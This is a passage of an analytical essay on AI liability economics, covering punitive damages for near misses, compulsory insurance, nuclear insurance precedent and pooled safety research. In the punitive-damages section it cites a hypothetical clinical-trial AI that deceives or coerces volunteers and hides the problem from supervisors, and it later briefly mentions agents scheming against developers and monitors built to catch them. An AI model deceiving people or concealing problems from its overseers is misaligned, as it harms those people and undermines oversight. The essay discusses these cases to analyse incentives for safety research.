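A small developer would respond less to liability. One with $5 billion could pay in full only for disasters just above the threshold, so its incentive to prevent a disaster would stop growing once the damages exceeded what it could pay. Large companies might leave the most dangerous work to small, separate ones, although the model bill would make a large company jointly liable if it had developed an earlier version of the AI model.

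A broader rule would also cover everyday harm, which the largest developers can easily afford to pay for. A company with $131 billion in cash would save the full $200 million from the everyday programme, so limited assets would not weaken its incentive to fund that programme. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that smaller companies may be unable to pay even for everyday harm. A rule that covers only catastrophes would leave developers with only the incentive to prevent catastrophes, which insolvency weakens.

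During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, Weil criticised Anthropic for urging legislators to rely on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. He argued that the courts might no longer work after a large enough catastrophe, and that in the worst case nobody would be alive to sue. He would rather make developers pay extra after smaller accidents, while they still have the money.

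## Punitive damages and compulsory insurance for harms no developer can pay

Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of the victim's compensation. American courts mostly reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants courts to award them after near misses, so that the developer pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the injuries it caused.

The existing economic case for punitive damages doesn't cover harms that no developer can pay. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should ordinarily award such damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If fraud victims can identify the developer only half the time, doubling the damages in the cases they win makes the developer expect to pay for all the fraud. In the earlier example, where the developer paid for 80% of everyday harm, multiplying every award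 by 1.25 would raise the everyday programme's savings from $160 million back to $200 million.

The multiplier would not add any deterrent for the $5 trillion disaster. If courts could trace only one such disaster in ten, they would multiply the damages by ten and order a company with $500 billion to pay $50 trillion. The company would lose everything with or without the multiplier, so Weil would impose punitive damages for a smaller event that the developer survives.

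### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

A developer with $500 billion in reachable assets could not pay for $4.5 trillion of the disaster's harm. At a yearly chance of 0.10%, the expected harm that no court could make it pay for afterwards is $4.5 billion a year. Suppose the developer's models also cause a near miss about once every ten years, and each one does $100 million of harm that victims can sue over. An award of $45 billion per near miss would then cost the developer an average of $4.5 billion a year, equal to the expected unpaid harm.

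Research that made near misses and catastrophes a fifth less likely would save the developer $900 million a year in punitive damages. It would also save the developer $100 million by making it less likely to lose its own $500 billion. These savings total $1 billion, equal to the harm the research would prevent, so the developer would fund the $150 million programme.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, and instead of telling its supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was aligned when it released it, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done something much worse. If releasing the trial system created a one in a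 million chance of human extinction, Weil would charge the developer a millionth of the cost of extinction. At $10 million a life, counting only the eight billion people now alive, that is $80 billion.

He divides the charge among plaintiffs with a formula:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction is a ratio of two elasticities. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this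 elasticity across all compensable harms.

In the running example, N is $4.5 billion a year. A near miss does $100 million of harm and has a one in ten chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Dividing the actual harm by the expected harm gives ten, so the award is ten times N, or $45 billion. Weil suggests at one point that juries could instead add up the harm a system has actually done. That would make the fraction one and the award $4.5 billion, and the developer would expect to pay for only a tenth of the risk it creates.

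### Which research the awards would reward

A fixed award of $45 billion would have a serious flaw, because a developer could save as much by training its models not to cause the particular incidents that lead to lawsuits as by making them safer.

The first of Weil's two answers is that the formula raises the award when near misses become rarer but the catastrophic risk doesn't fall. If a narrow fix removes a fifth of near misses and nothing else, the same $4.5 billion has to be recovered from fewer near misses, so the award for each rises to $56.25 billion and the developer saves nothing. The savings below exclude compensatory damages and the developer's own assets.

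| What the research achieves | Catastrophic harm prevented per year | Saving if every award is $45 billion | Saving under Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth fewer near misses and catastrophes | $1 billion | $900 million | $900 million |
| A fifth fewer near misses only | $0 | $900 million | $0 |
| A fifth fewer catastrophes only | $1 billion | $0 | $900 million |
| No near misses, as many catastrophes | $0 | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

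The elasticities also direct more of the money to the injuries most closely related to catastrophe. Suppose a near miss injures two groups of people, each with $50 million in losses. A deceptive agent harmed the first group, and preventing that kind of deception would reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion, so the elasticity is 1. A software fault with an elasticity of 0.2 harmed the second group. The first group would get $37.5 billion of the $45 billion and the second would get $7.5 billion, so the developer would have five times as much reason to prevent the deception as to prevent the software fault.

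Neither punitive damages nor compulsory insurance solves the problem in the table's last row. A developer that eliminates every near miss pays no punitive damages, even if its models are as dangerous as before. Weil mentions this exception himself. Training away the small incidents would also remove the warnings they provide.

### What the Constitution allows

Punitive damages for near misses would need two changes to American law. Courts would have to award them even when the developer did not act with malice or recklessness, which a state legislature could allow by statute. Courts would also have to award far more than the plaintiff's loss. The due process clause of the US Constitution is an obstacle to such large awards, and no legislature can override it.

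In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against the insurer State Farm, whose customers had won $1 million in compensation. The Court said that single-digit multiples of compensatory damages are more likely to satisfy due process. The award in the running example is 450 times the victims' losses. At nine times, it would be $900 million. Research that made near misses a fifth less likely would then save the developer $18 million a year in punitive damages instead of $900 million. A near miss would have to do $5 billion of harm to support a $45 billion award at that ratio.

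Weil could cite *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on actual damages of $19,000. An oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to try to avoid paying royalties. The justices who wrote the lead opinion considered the company's bad faith, its wealth and the millions of dollars at stake, so punitive damages can reflect harm that a defendant nearly caused.

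But the U.S. Supreme Court later held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm has to be harm to the plaintiff. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court ruled that a jury may consider other people's injuries when it decides how badly the defendant behaved, but may not punish the defendant directly for those injuries. In a lawsuit over a near miss, nearly all the potential victims of a $5 trillion disaster would be people other than the plaintiff, and they wouldn't have been injured yet.

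Many economists dislike these limits. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, says the ten-to-one ceiling makes no economic sense, since the right multiple depends on how often the defendant escapes liability. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, reads the State Farm ruling as mainly an objection to one state punishing conduct in other states. To get around the limits, she proposes separate "societal" damages to compensate people whom the defendant hurt but who aren't in court. These might help with untraced fraud but would do little for Weil's proposal, because people who were only at risk have no loss to compensate.

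Sharkey's article does describe one practice that could fund research directly. When the article was written, eight states sent part of each punitive award to a public fund, and Weil has proposed paying part of the awards in AI cases into an AI safety fund. Half of even a $900 million award would pay for three $150 million programmes. Developers would be funding this research involuntarily, and only after harm had occurred.

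### Rare warnings and noisy awards

The scheme also depends on near misses, and Weil accepts that it would work badly if developers expected few such warnings before a catastrophe. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be. If they happened once a century, the award would be $450 billion, close to everything the developer has. If they happened once in a thousand years, it would be $4.5 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. A start-up with $5 billion in assets couldn't pay the required award even if near misses happened every ten years.

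Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would improve safety much even where near misses are common. He argues that harms that reliably go along with catastrophic risk might be hard to find and that juries' estimates of the connection would vary wildly, so developers would get "a very oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix. He suspects that some developers would rather spend the money on lawyers.

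Weil replies that juries only have to be right on average. This is a good argument that developers will expect to pay large damages, but it seems weaker as an argument that they will fund research. A developer gains from a research programme only if juries would award less because of it, and here juries would have to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.08% from one of 0.10%. A jury that would award $45 billion at either level would be roughly right about the risk, but the developer would still have no reason to fund research that prevented only catastrophes.

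Weil hopes that model evaluations can supply the numbers. For each route to catastrophe, experts would estimate whether the model was capable of it and, if so, how likely the model was to attempt it. Adding up the routes gives a minimum for N. The experts would have to base their estimates on what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model, not on the near miss. No evaluation can yet measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but with tens of billions of dollars depending on the answer, both sides in a lawsuit would pay a great deal for better evaluations. So Weil's proposal might finance evaluation research sooner than alignment research.

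Trout would charge developers in advance instead. Under his scheme, the government would promise to cover uninsurable disasters and charge a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including developers, which would pay respondents more when their answer was more common than other respondents predicted. Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, so the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. In the running example, the fee for the uncollectable part would be $4.5 billion a year. A programme that persuaded the experts that the risk had fallen by a fifth would save the developer $900 million a year, even if no near miss had occurred. The constitutional limit on the ratio for punitive damages would not apply to the fee. However, the scheme depends on experts being able to recognise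 a real improvement, and they have no record of past disasters against which to check their estimates.

### How a premium could reward research

Compulsory insurance would also charge developers early, but private insurers would set the price. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes it as an alternative to bills that would have developers hire licensed private auditors, such as the FRONTIER Act introduced in the House in July. An auditor who depends on the developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer has a reason to be careful because it must pay the claims.

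For everyday harm, the main advantage of insurance is that it could reward the developer sooner. At a 10% discount rate, the everyday programme loses money if its $200 million saving in damages takes four years to materialise. An insurer that recognised the improvement could cut next year's premium by $200 million, which is worth $182 million today. The developer would fund the programme as long as the insurer passed on at least 83% of the saving.

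If the insurer passed on much less, insurance would weaken the developer's reason to fund research. Research saves a fully insured developer only what the insurer takes off the premium, which is nothing if the premium depends on revenue alone. Economists call this weakened incentive moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers pay part of each claim, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those who ignore their advice.

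A developer that can pay for its everyday harm therefore doesn't need compulsory insurance as an incentive. The case for a mandate is stronger for catastrophes, since a developer has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. The catastrophic programme was worth funding only to a developer with at least $750 billion at stake. If the law made the developer in the example add $250 billion of cover to its $500 billion in assets, the insurer would expect to pay $250 million a year in claims. The programme would lower that by $50 million which, added to the $100 million the developer already saves, would be just enough for the programme to break even.

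The premium would also depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. Executives who think the chance of disaster is 0.01% would consider a $250 million premium absurd, but they would still have a reason to do whatever lowers it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks this matters because the companies that move fastest are likely to underestimate the risk most.

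No insurer sells $250 billion of cover to one company. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the largest policies at around $10 billion. Under his punitive damages scheme, courts would start by assuming that only modest harms are insurable. A developer that could show it had $100 billion of cover would owe punitive damages only for risks above that amount.

Weil concedes that insurers won't price the extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has no more reason than the developer to worry about the disaster's full size. But he argues that better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents reduce both insurable and uninsurable harm. That is plausible, but these are mostly known safeguards. An insurer can check whether a developer has installed a monitor much more easily than it can judge whether a new training method has made a model honest.

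Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, to the cost of insuring victims twice. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover, and strict liability would make developers buy a second layer for the same injuries. Customers would pay for it through higher prices. Strict liability could make AI safer and still leave the people it protects worse off, if the extra safety were worth less to them than the extra insurance costs.

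### What insurers need to know, and what they cover in 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges AI risks by criteria that insurance scholars have used since the 1980s. These criteria include whether losses happen at random, how large the largest loss could be, how much more the customer knows than the insurer, and whether customers will pay a premium that covers the risk. Chatbot errors meet these criteria fairly well. A frontier developer's catastrophic risk meets most of them poorly, because the loss has no obvious upper limit and the developer knows far more about its models than any insurer does.

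Weil thinks insurers could base prices on the computing power used to train a model, its evaluation results and how widely the developer has released it, all of which they can observe before any loss. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reconsider the price if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights. Insurers charge extra when they can't tell how large a risk is, so a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to assess. This would reward evaluation and perhaps interpretability research, even before either had prevented any harm.

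The insurance market is a long way from this. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk from AI agents sits in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. Insurers have begun to respond by adding exclusions for AI, though some sell explicit cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Most of these products are for businesses that use AI.

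Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face, even though the harms at issue are far smaller than a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think explicit cover worth billions of dollars per business is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the model provider. That may be prudent, but it would leave the failures that alignment research is meant to prevent uninsured.

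### The nuclear precedent

The closest working example of compulsory insurance for catastrophes is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Private insurers had never seen a reactor melt down, and no power company could have paid for the worst case. The act combines several sources of money:

- The operator of each plant buys private insurance, now about $500 million.
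- If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute to a second layer of roughly $15 billion.
- Beyond that, the operators' liability ends and the government decides what to do.

Victims of a serious accident don't have to prove fault, and the operator is liable even if a supplier caused the harm. Trout would apply much of this to frontier AI. He defends the cap on liability by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap well above the developer's assets, backed by insurance, still puts more money at stake. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

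The insurers priced nuclear risk better than the government did. In the 1970s, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had put it at once in 20,000 years. The government also set its indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so running the plant more safely didn't lower an operator's fee.

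The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Operators must belong to the institute to join the industry's mutual insurer, which its customers own. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

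Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. Their contribution is hard to separate from the regulator's, or from the effect of the alarm that followed the Three Mile Island accident. The work he describes also consists of modelling risks, rating plants, training operators and inspecting. The AI equivalent would be evaluation and monitoring, rather than research to invent a new training method.

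Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version of the second layer for AI, in which frontier developers would jointly pay for any catastrophe that one of them could not afford alone. Suppose five developers with $500 billion each shared liability this way. If one of them caused the $5 trillion disaster, all five would lose everything. The catastrophic programme would still save that developer only $100 million, but it would also save each of its four rivals $100 million. Together the five would gain $500 million from research that costs $150 million, so the rivals would have good reason to demand it or help pay for it.

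Developers might not agree to form a pool. Each would prefer that the others paid, and they would have to let competitors inspect their most valuable secrets. The pool would also be weaker than it looks, because the United States has only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than 90 nuclear reactors. A disaster that frightened customers away from AI would also reduce the value of every developer just as the claims arrived.

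### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to do little to make AI safer, based on the history of cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers didn't foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response. They assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and competition discouraged more intrusive checks. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

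They expect the same problems with AI, and worse ones. Nobody agrees on which safeguards work best, and a victim of an AI-assisted attack may never learn that AI was involved.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks insurers have learned from it. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require a few measures that clearly help, such as two-step login. An insurer can also test an AI model by attacking it at little cost, which nobody could do with a reactor. He also argues that even crude premiums do some good, because a developer will be more cautious about expanding if its premiums rise with the scale of its activity.

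On research, though, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument so far. A premium based on scale would encourage a developer to grow more slowly but wouldn't reward it for making its models safer. The security measures that cyber insurers agreed to require already existed. For a premium to reward alignment research, the insurer would have to recognise that a new method works, and cyber insurers took two decades to recognise the value of a second login step.

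Trout's best counterexamples involve insurers who paid for research themselves. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they were paying for the fires that faulty wiring caused. Car insurers later funded crash ratings and research on headlights. An insurer that covers most of an industry benefits from safer methods no matter which customer uses them.

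Trout would try to recreate those conditions with a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, and by encouraging the few frontier developers to form a mutual insurer. He would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives. Because a captive pays claims with its parent's own money, it provides no independent assessment of the risk and adds little to what victims can collect.

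A mutual might well fund research, but it would still be limited by what its members can pay. If the five developers' combined $2.5 trillion were at stake, the mutual would bear half of the harm from a $5 trillion disaster, compared with a tenth for one developer alone. The catastrophic programme would then be worth three times its cost to the mutual, provided that somebody can persuade or compel the developers to join.

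## Safety research that rivals can use without paying

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its own models cause would still owe nothing for the harm that other companies' models cause. If it found a way to make agents reliably honest and its rivals copied the method, their models would do less harm too, but the developer would get none of the resulting savings. Companies tend to do too little research when these benefits to others, called spillovers, are large.

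In a 1962 essay, the economist Kenneth Arrow predicted that private companies would spend too little on research, especially basic research. An idea may be expensive to find, but copying it costs almost nothing. The inventor can try to sell it, but buyers can't tell what it is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay.

Weil accepts that alignment research is a public good. Companies can use an idea without using it up, and others usually learn of it once one company puts it to use. He sees liability as a remedy for the risk that developers impose on strangers, which is a separate problem, and writes that on its own it "is not an effective tool for solving public good problems".

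Trout adds that safety research is largely an upfront cost, which is the same however many customers a developer has. If ten developers shared the business that five have now, each would cause about half as much everyday harm. The $150 million everyday programme would then save each of them $100 million instead of $200 million, and none would fund it alone. Trout expects spillovers to matter more for exploratory work than for small improvements in established techniques. But an established technique may itself have begun as research that helped competitors. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and developers across the industry have built on it since.

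### When spillovers stop the research

Suppose five developers each pose the same risks as the one in the running example, and a method one of them discovers works equally well for the others. Each programme still costs $150 million.

| What the developers pay for | Yearly saving to the one that does the research | Yearly saving to all five |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm, in full | $200 million | $1 billion |
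| Catastrophic harm, in full | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Catastrophic harm, up to $500 billion each | $100 million | $500 million |
| The same, if courts trace one catastrophe in ten | $10 million | $50 million |

A developer that pays in full would fund either programme for its own benefit, which its rivals' gains don't reduce. Spillovers matter more for later research. If each new programme removes a fifth of the remaining harm, the developer stops after nine programmes on catastrophic harm or two on everyday harm. The five developers together would still gain from a sixteenth programme on catastrophic harm and a ninth on everyday harm. In Shavell's notation, they would continue until −p′(R) × 5H = 1.

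A developer might also wait for a rival to do the research first. If the harm is catastrophic, a developer that pays for it in full would lose about $83 million a month in savings by waiting, and within eight weeks would lose more than the programme costs. With everyday harm, it would lose only $17 million a month and could wait nine months before its losses reached the cost of the programme.

Game theorists call this standoff a volunteer's dilemma. If the five must decide at the same moment, one possible outcome is that each funds the research with some probability, chosen so that funding and waiting are worth the same. With a saving of B, a cost of C and a probability q that any one developer does not fund it, this means

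B − C = B × (1 − q⁴)

so q⁴ = C/B, and the chance that nobody does the research is q⁵. That comes to 9% for the catastrophic programme and 70% for the everyday one. Real developers can watch each other, and the largest may simply go ahead because it has the most to gain, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that waiting is a much greater threat to research that barely pays for itself.

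Competition could also take away part of the saving. While only one developer has the method, it pays less in damages and can undercut the others or earn more. Once all five have it, they may have to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. The everyday programme loses money if the developer passes on more than a quarter of its saving, and the catastrophic programme does so only above 85%.

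A developer with $500 billion in reachable assets would not fund the research programme on catastrophic harm, even if rivals could not copy it, because insolvency would limit the damages it paid. Developers could get round this problem by sharing the programme's cost.

### Sharing the cost

If each of the five developers contributed $30 million, each would come out $70 million ahead, and the research would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. The developers' gain depends on courts tracing most catastrophes to the right developer. If courts could trace only one in ten, the five would save $50 million in total after contributing $150 million, so even a pool would lose money.

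The pool may also be unstable, because two developers could pay for the research alone at $75 million each. A developer outside the pool would get the full $100 million saving without contributing. Members would have a reason to leave until only two remained, and those two would stay because the research would end if either left. A pool funding a $450 million programme would be more stable, since it would need all five developers.

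Members could discourage leaving by keeping the results to themselves. But a general training method would be hard to keep secret, because employees who change jobs would still know it. Secrecy would also leave the other companies' models as dangerous as before.

Some alignment methods also make a model more useful. In Trout's example, a company that solved hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact, would gain a large advantage over its rivals. A developer that pools its research pays $30 million instead of $150 million, but it would rather pay the whole cost if keeping the method to itself would bring in more than $120 million in extra profit. Commercial benefits like this make it more likely that someone does the research, but less likely that they share it.

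### Competition law

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could make catastrophes less likely, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that a researcher who finds a risk that also affects a rival's model needs a lawyer's permission to contact the rival, and that the lawyer has no clear rule to apply. Its authors' organisation advised on a bill to relax antitrust rules. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public for views on new guidance, according to ProMarket.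 The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Anthropic as saying that more clarity would help determine whether and how labs can collaborate on safety standards.

Pooled research is probably legally safer than cooperation to slow AI development, which caused most of the controversy in 2026. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating such a slowdown. The companies also sought a broad exemption for a joint slowdown, and the Trump administration was hostile to the request, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An agreement to delay products can look like a restriction of output, which courts may condemn without weighing its benefits, but a joint laboratory need not restrict what anyone sells.

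Under a 1984 federal statute, companies that register a joint research venture can also limit their antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. Just Security considers the procedure of little use for quick, informal exchanges between researchers, but a $150 million programme would need formal contracts anyway.

OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption even for coordinated slowdowns, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for setting standards that keep competitors out.

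Guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, which is why Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a statute. Their bill would protect companies that share information or help each other to deal with listed risks, including a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address the listed risks. Exclusivity could be hard to prove for alignment research, because so much of it also improves the product.

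### Why developers might share anyway

Frontier developers are few enough to notice which of them isn't contributing. They also share an interest in avoiding disasters, since one company's accident may turn customers and governments against the whole industry.

Suppose a disaster at one developer would also cost each of the other four $100 billion in lost business. If all five adopted the catastrophic programme's methods, each would save $100 million from the lower risk of its own disaster and $80 million from the lower risk at its rivals. That $180 million is more than the programme costs, so a single developer would fund it and give the results away. The developer would break even if each rival's disaster cost it $62.5 billion.

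After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators learned how much they depended on each other's reputations. Trout recounts that the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other operators pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

A shared reputation doesn't remove the temptation to free ride, however. A developer that cuts corners keeps the money it saves, while its rivals bear part of the loss if something goes wrong. The nuclear operators had been in a similar position. The Price-Anderson Act had made them share the cost of each other's serious accidents since 1975, but they didn't set up an effective system for policing each other until after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout concludes that shared liability may not be enough to make AI developers cooperate before a disaster.

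### Buying safety methods from outsiders

Strict liability for every developer would create customers for safety research. An outside laboratory that owed no damages itself could spend $150 million on the catastrophic programme and license the results to five developers. Each developer would be willing to pay up to $100 million, and the laboratory would need only $30 million from each to cover its spending.

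A negligence rule would also create customers for a new safety method, but developers would have to buy it only once it was well enough known for a jury to expect them to use it. The inventor would therefore bear more of the risk than under strict liability.

Researchers outside the frontier developers have already done some of the pioneering safety work. Trout traces research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, to papers from two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR. Both published their results, so developers could use them for free, and strict liability wouldn't by itself give either group more money.

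A laboratory that wants to charge for its safety research has to show buyers enough to convince them, but as Arrow pointed out, they may then have no need to pay. Patents are supposed to solve this by letting inventors disclose an idea and still collect fees, but they may work poorly for training methods. Since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, American courts have rejected many software patents as abstract ideas, and a patent holder can't easily discover how a rival trained its model.

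Services are easier to sell than ideas. A testing company can examine a model without explaining how it designed every test, and a developer can buy monitoring software without learning how to build it. The market that strict liability creates would therefore probably support evaluation and monitoring better than new ways of training models.

### What developers can keep secret

Some safety research is of little use to rivals. If a developer discovers why its current model ignores a particular kind of instruction, the explanation may depend on that model's weights, in which case a rival would have to repeat the investigation on its own model. But the interpretability technique behind the discovery could work on any similar model. Rivals therefore gain less from narrow fixes than from the general methods that would prevent the most harm, which gives developers another reason to favour narrow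 fixes.

Strict liability could also make developers more secretive. A company that publishes a safety method today may give up little money. If the method cut the company's damages under strict liability by $200 million a year, publishing it would give competitors the same advantage. Secrecy may lead to more research by helping developers recover its cost, but each discovery then protects fewer people.

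In the running example, a developer that kept the catastrophic programme's results secret would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year instead of $5 billion. If its four rivals also paid damages in full, they would each repeat the research, and the five would spend $750 million on work that could have cost $150 million. If the rivals had too few assets for liability to make the research worthwhile, $4 billion of preventable expected harm a year would remain. Outside researchers would also be unable to check whether a secret method worked.

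Developers would have more reason to share research on catastrophes, because a rival's disaster could hurt them too. They have much less to fear from ordinary fraud claims against a rival, so they would be most likely to keep research on everyday harms to themselves.

### What developers and nuclear operators have funded together

The most direct example of developers pooling money for safety research is a fund at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. That is about a fifteenth of what one programme costs in the running example. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic alone spends that much on computing for safety work in about three days.

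In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced more than $5 million in grants for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Many of the projects evaluate what models can do in biology or hacking. One, at Apollo Research, builds monitors to catch agents that scheme against their developers. The forum will spend the fund's remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

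All members of the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to share what they learn about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *Progress Update* specifically mentions chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Sharing this information helps developers find out about problems, but someone still has to pay for the solutions. Just Security notes that the forum also leaves out SpaceXAI and all the smaller start-ups.

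The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is larger and more concerned with alignment itself. Its first round gave more than £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about $36 million, or a quarter of one programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include governments, charities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

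OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why a developer would pay for research it doesn't control. Developers are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Independent researchers can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans and would still matter if today's methods stopped working on more capable models. A developer would find it hard to keep the benefits of such work to itself, so Arrow's argument implies that the market will neglect it. OpenAI's grant was voluntary and small compared with its budget, so it is weak evidence that developers would pool large sums to reduce the damages they owe.

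Nuclear operators went much further. The institute they set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants also does research. Power companies had already founded the Electric Power Research Institute in the early 1970s, which pooled their money for research on all kinds of power generation, including work on nuclear safety. At the time, senators were considering a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity.

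But most of these power companies were regulated local monopolies. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers by helping one in California run its reactors more safely, and regulators generally let it recover research costs through electricity prices. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they give up much more when they share safety research.

### Subsidies, prizes and research mandates

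Weil suggests supporting safety research through prizes, other subsidies and direct government investment alongside liability. Liability would reduce the cost of this support. A developer with $500 billion in reachable assets already saves $100 million from the $150 million catastrophic programme, so a $50 million subsidy would be enough to make up the difference. A developer that gained nothing from the research would need the full $150 million. In return for the subsidy, the government could require the developer to publish its results. All five developers could then use them, which would prevent up to $5 billion of expected harm a year.

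Subsidies pay for effort, though, and a developer could claim them for research it was already planning or for product development relabelled as safety research. Grants to universities and non-profits are less prone to this problem, but their researchers may lack access to the most capable models.

A prize pays only for success, so if the programme has an even chance of working, a $100 million prize is worth $50 million to the developer on average, the same as the subsidy. The prize would have to be larger if several teams were competing for it. The sponsor must be able to recognise a solution, but doesn't need to know in advance which approach is best. Recognising a solution is feasible for a task such as finding a flaw that the organisers have hidden in a model. It is much harder to judge whether a training method has made a model honest outside the tests.

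A research mandate could require every developer to devote a fixed share of its revenue or computing power to safety, but each could still choose the projects that most helped its sales and leave the rest to its rivals. Trout prefers an indirect version, in which the law would make developers join a mutual insurer that would in effect also be a research venture. Even so, he doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products.

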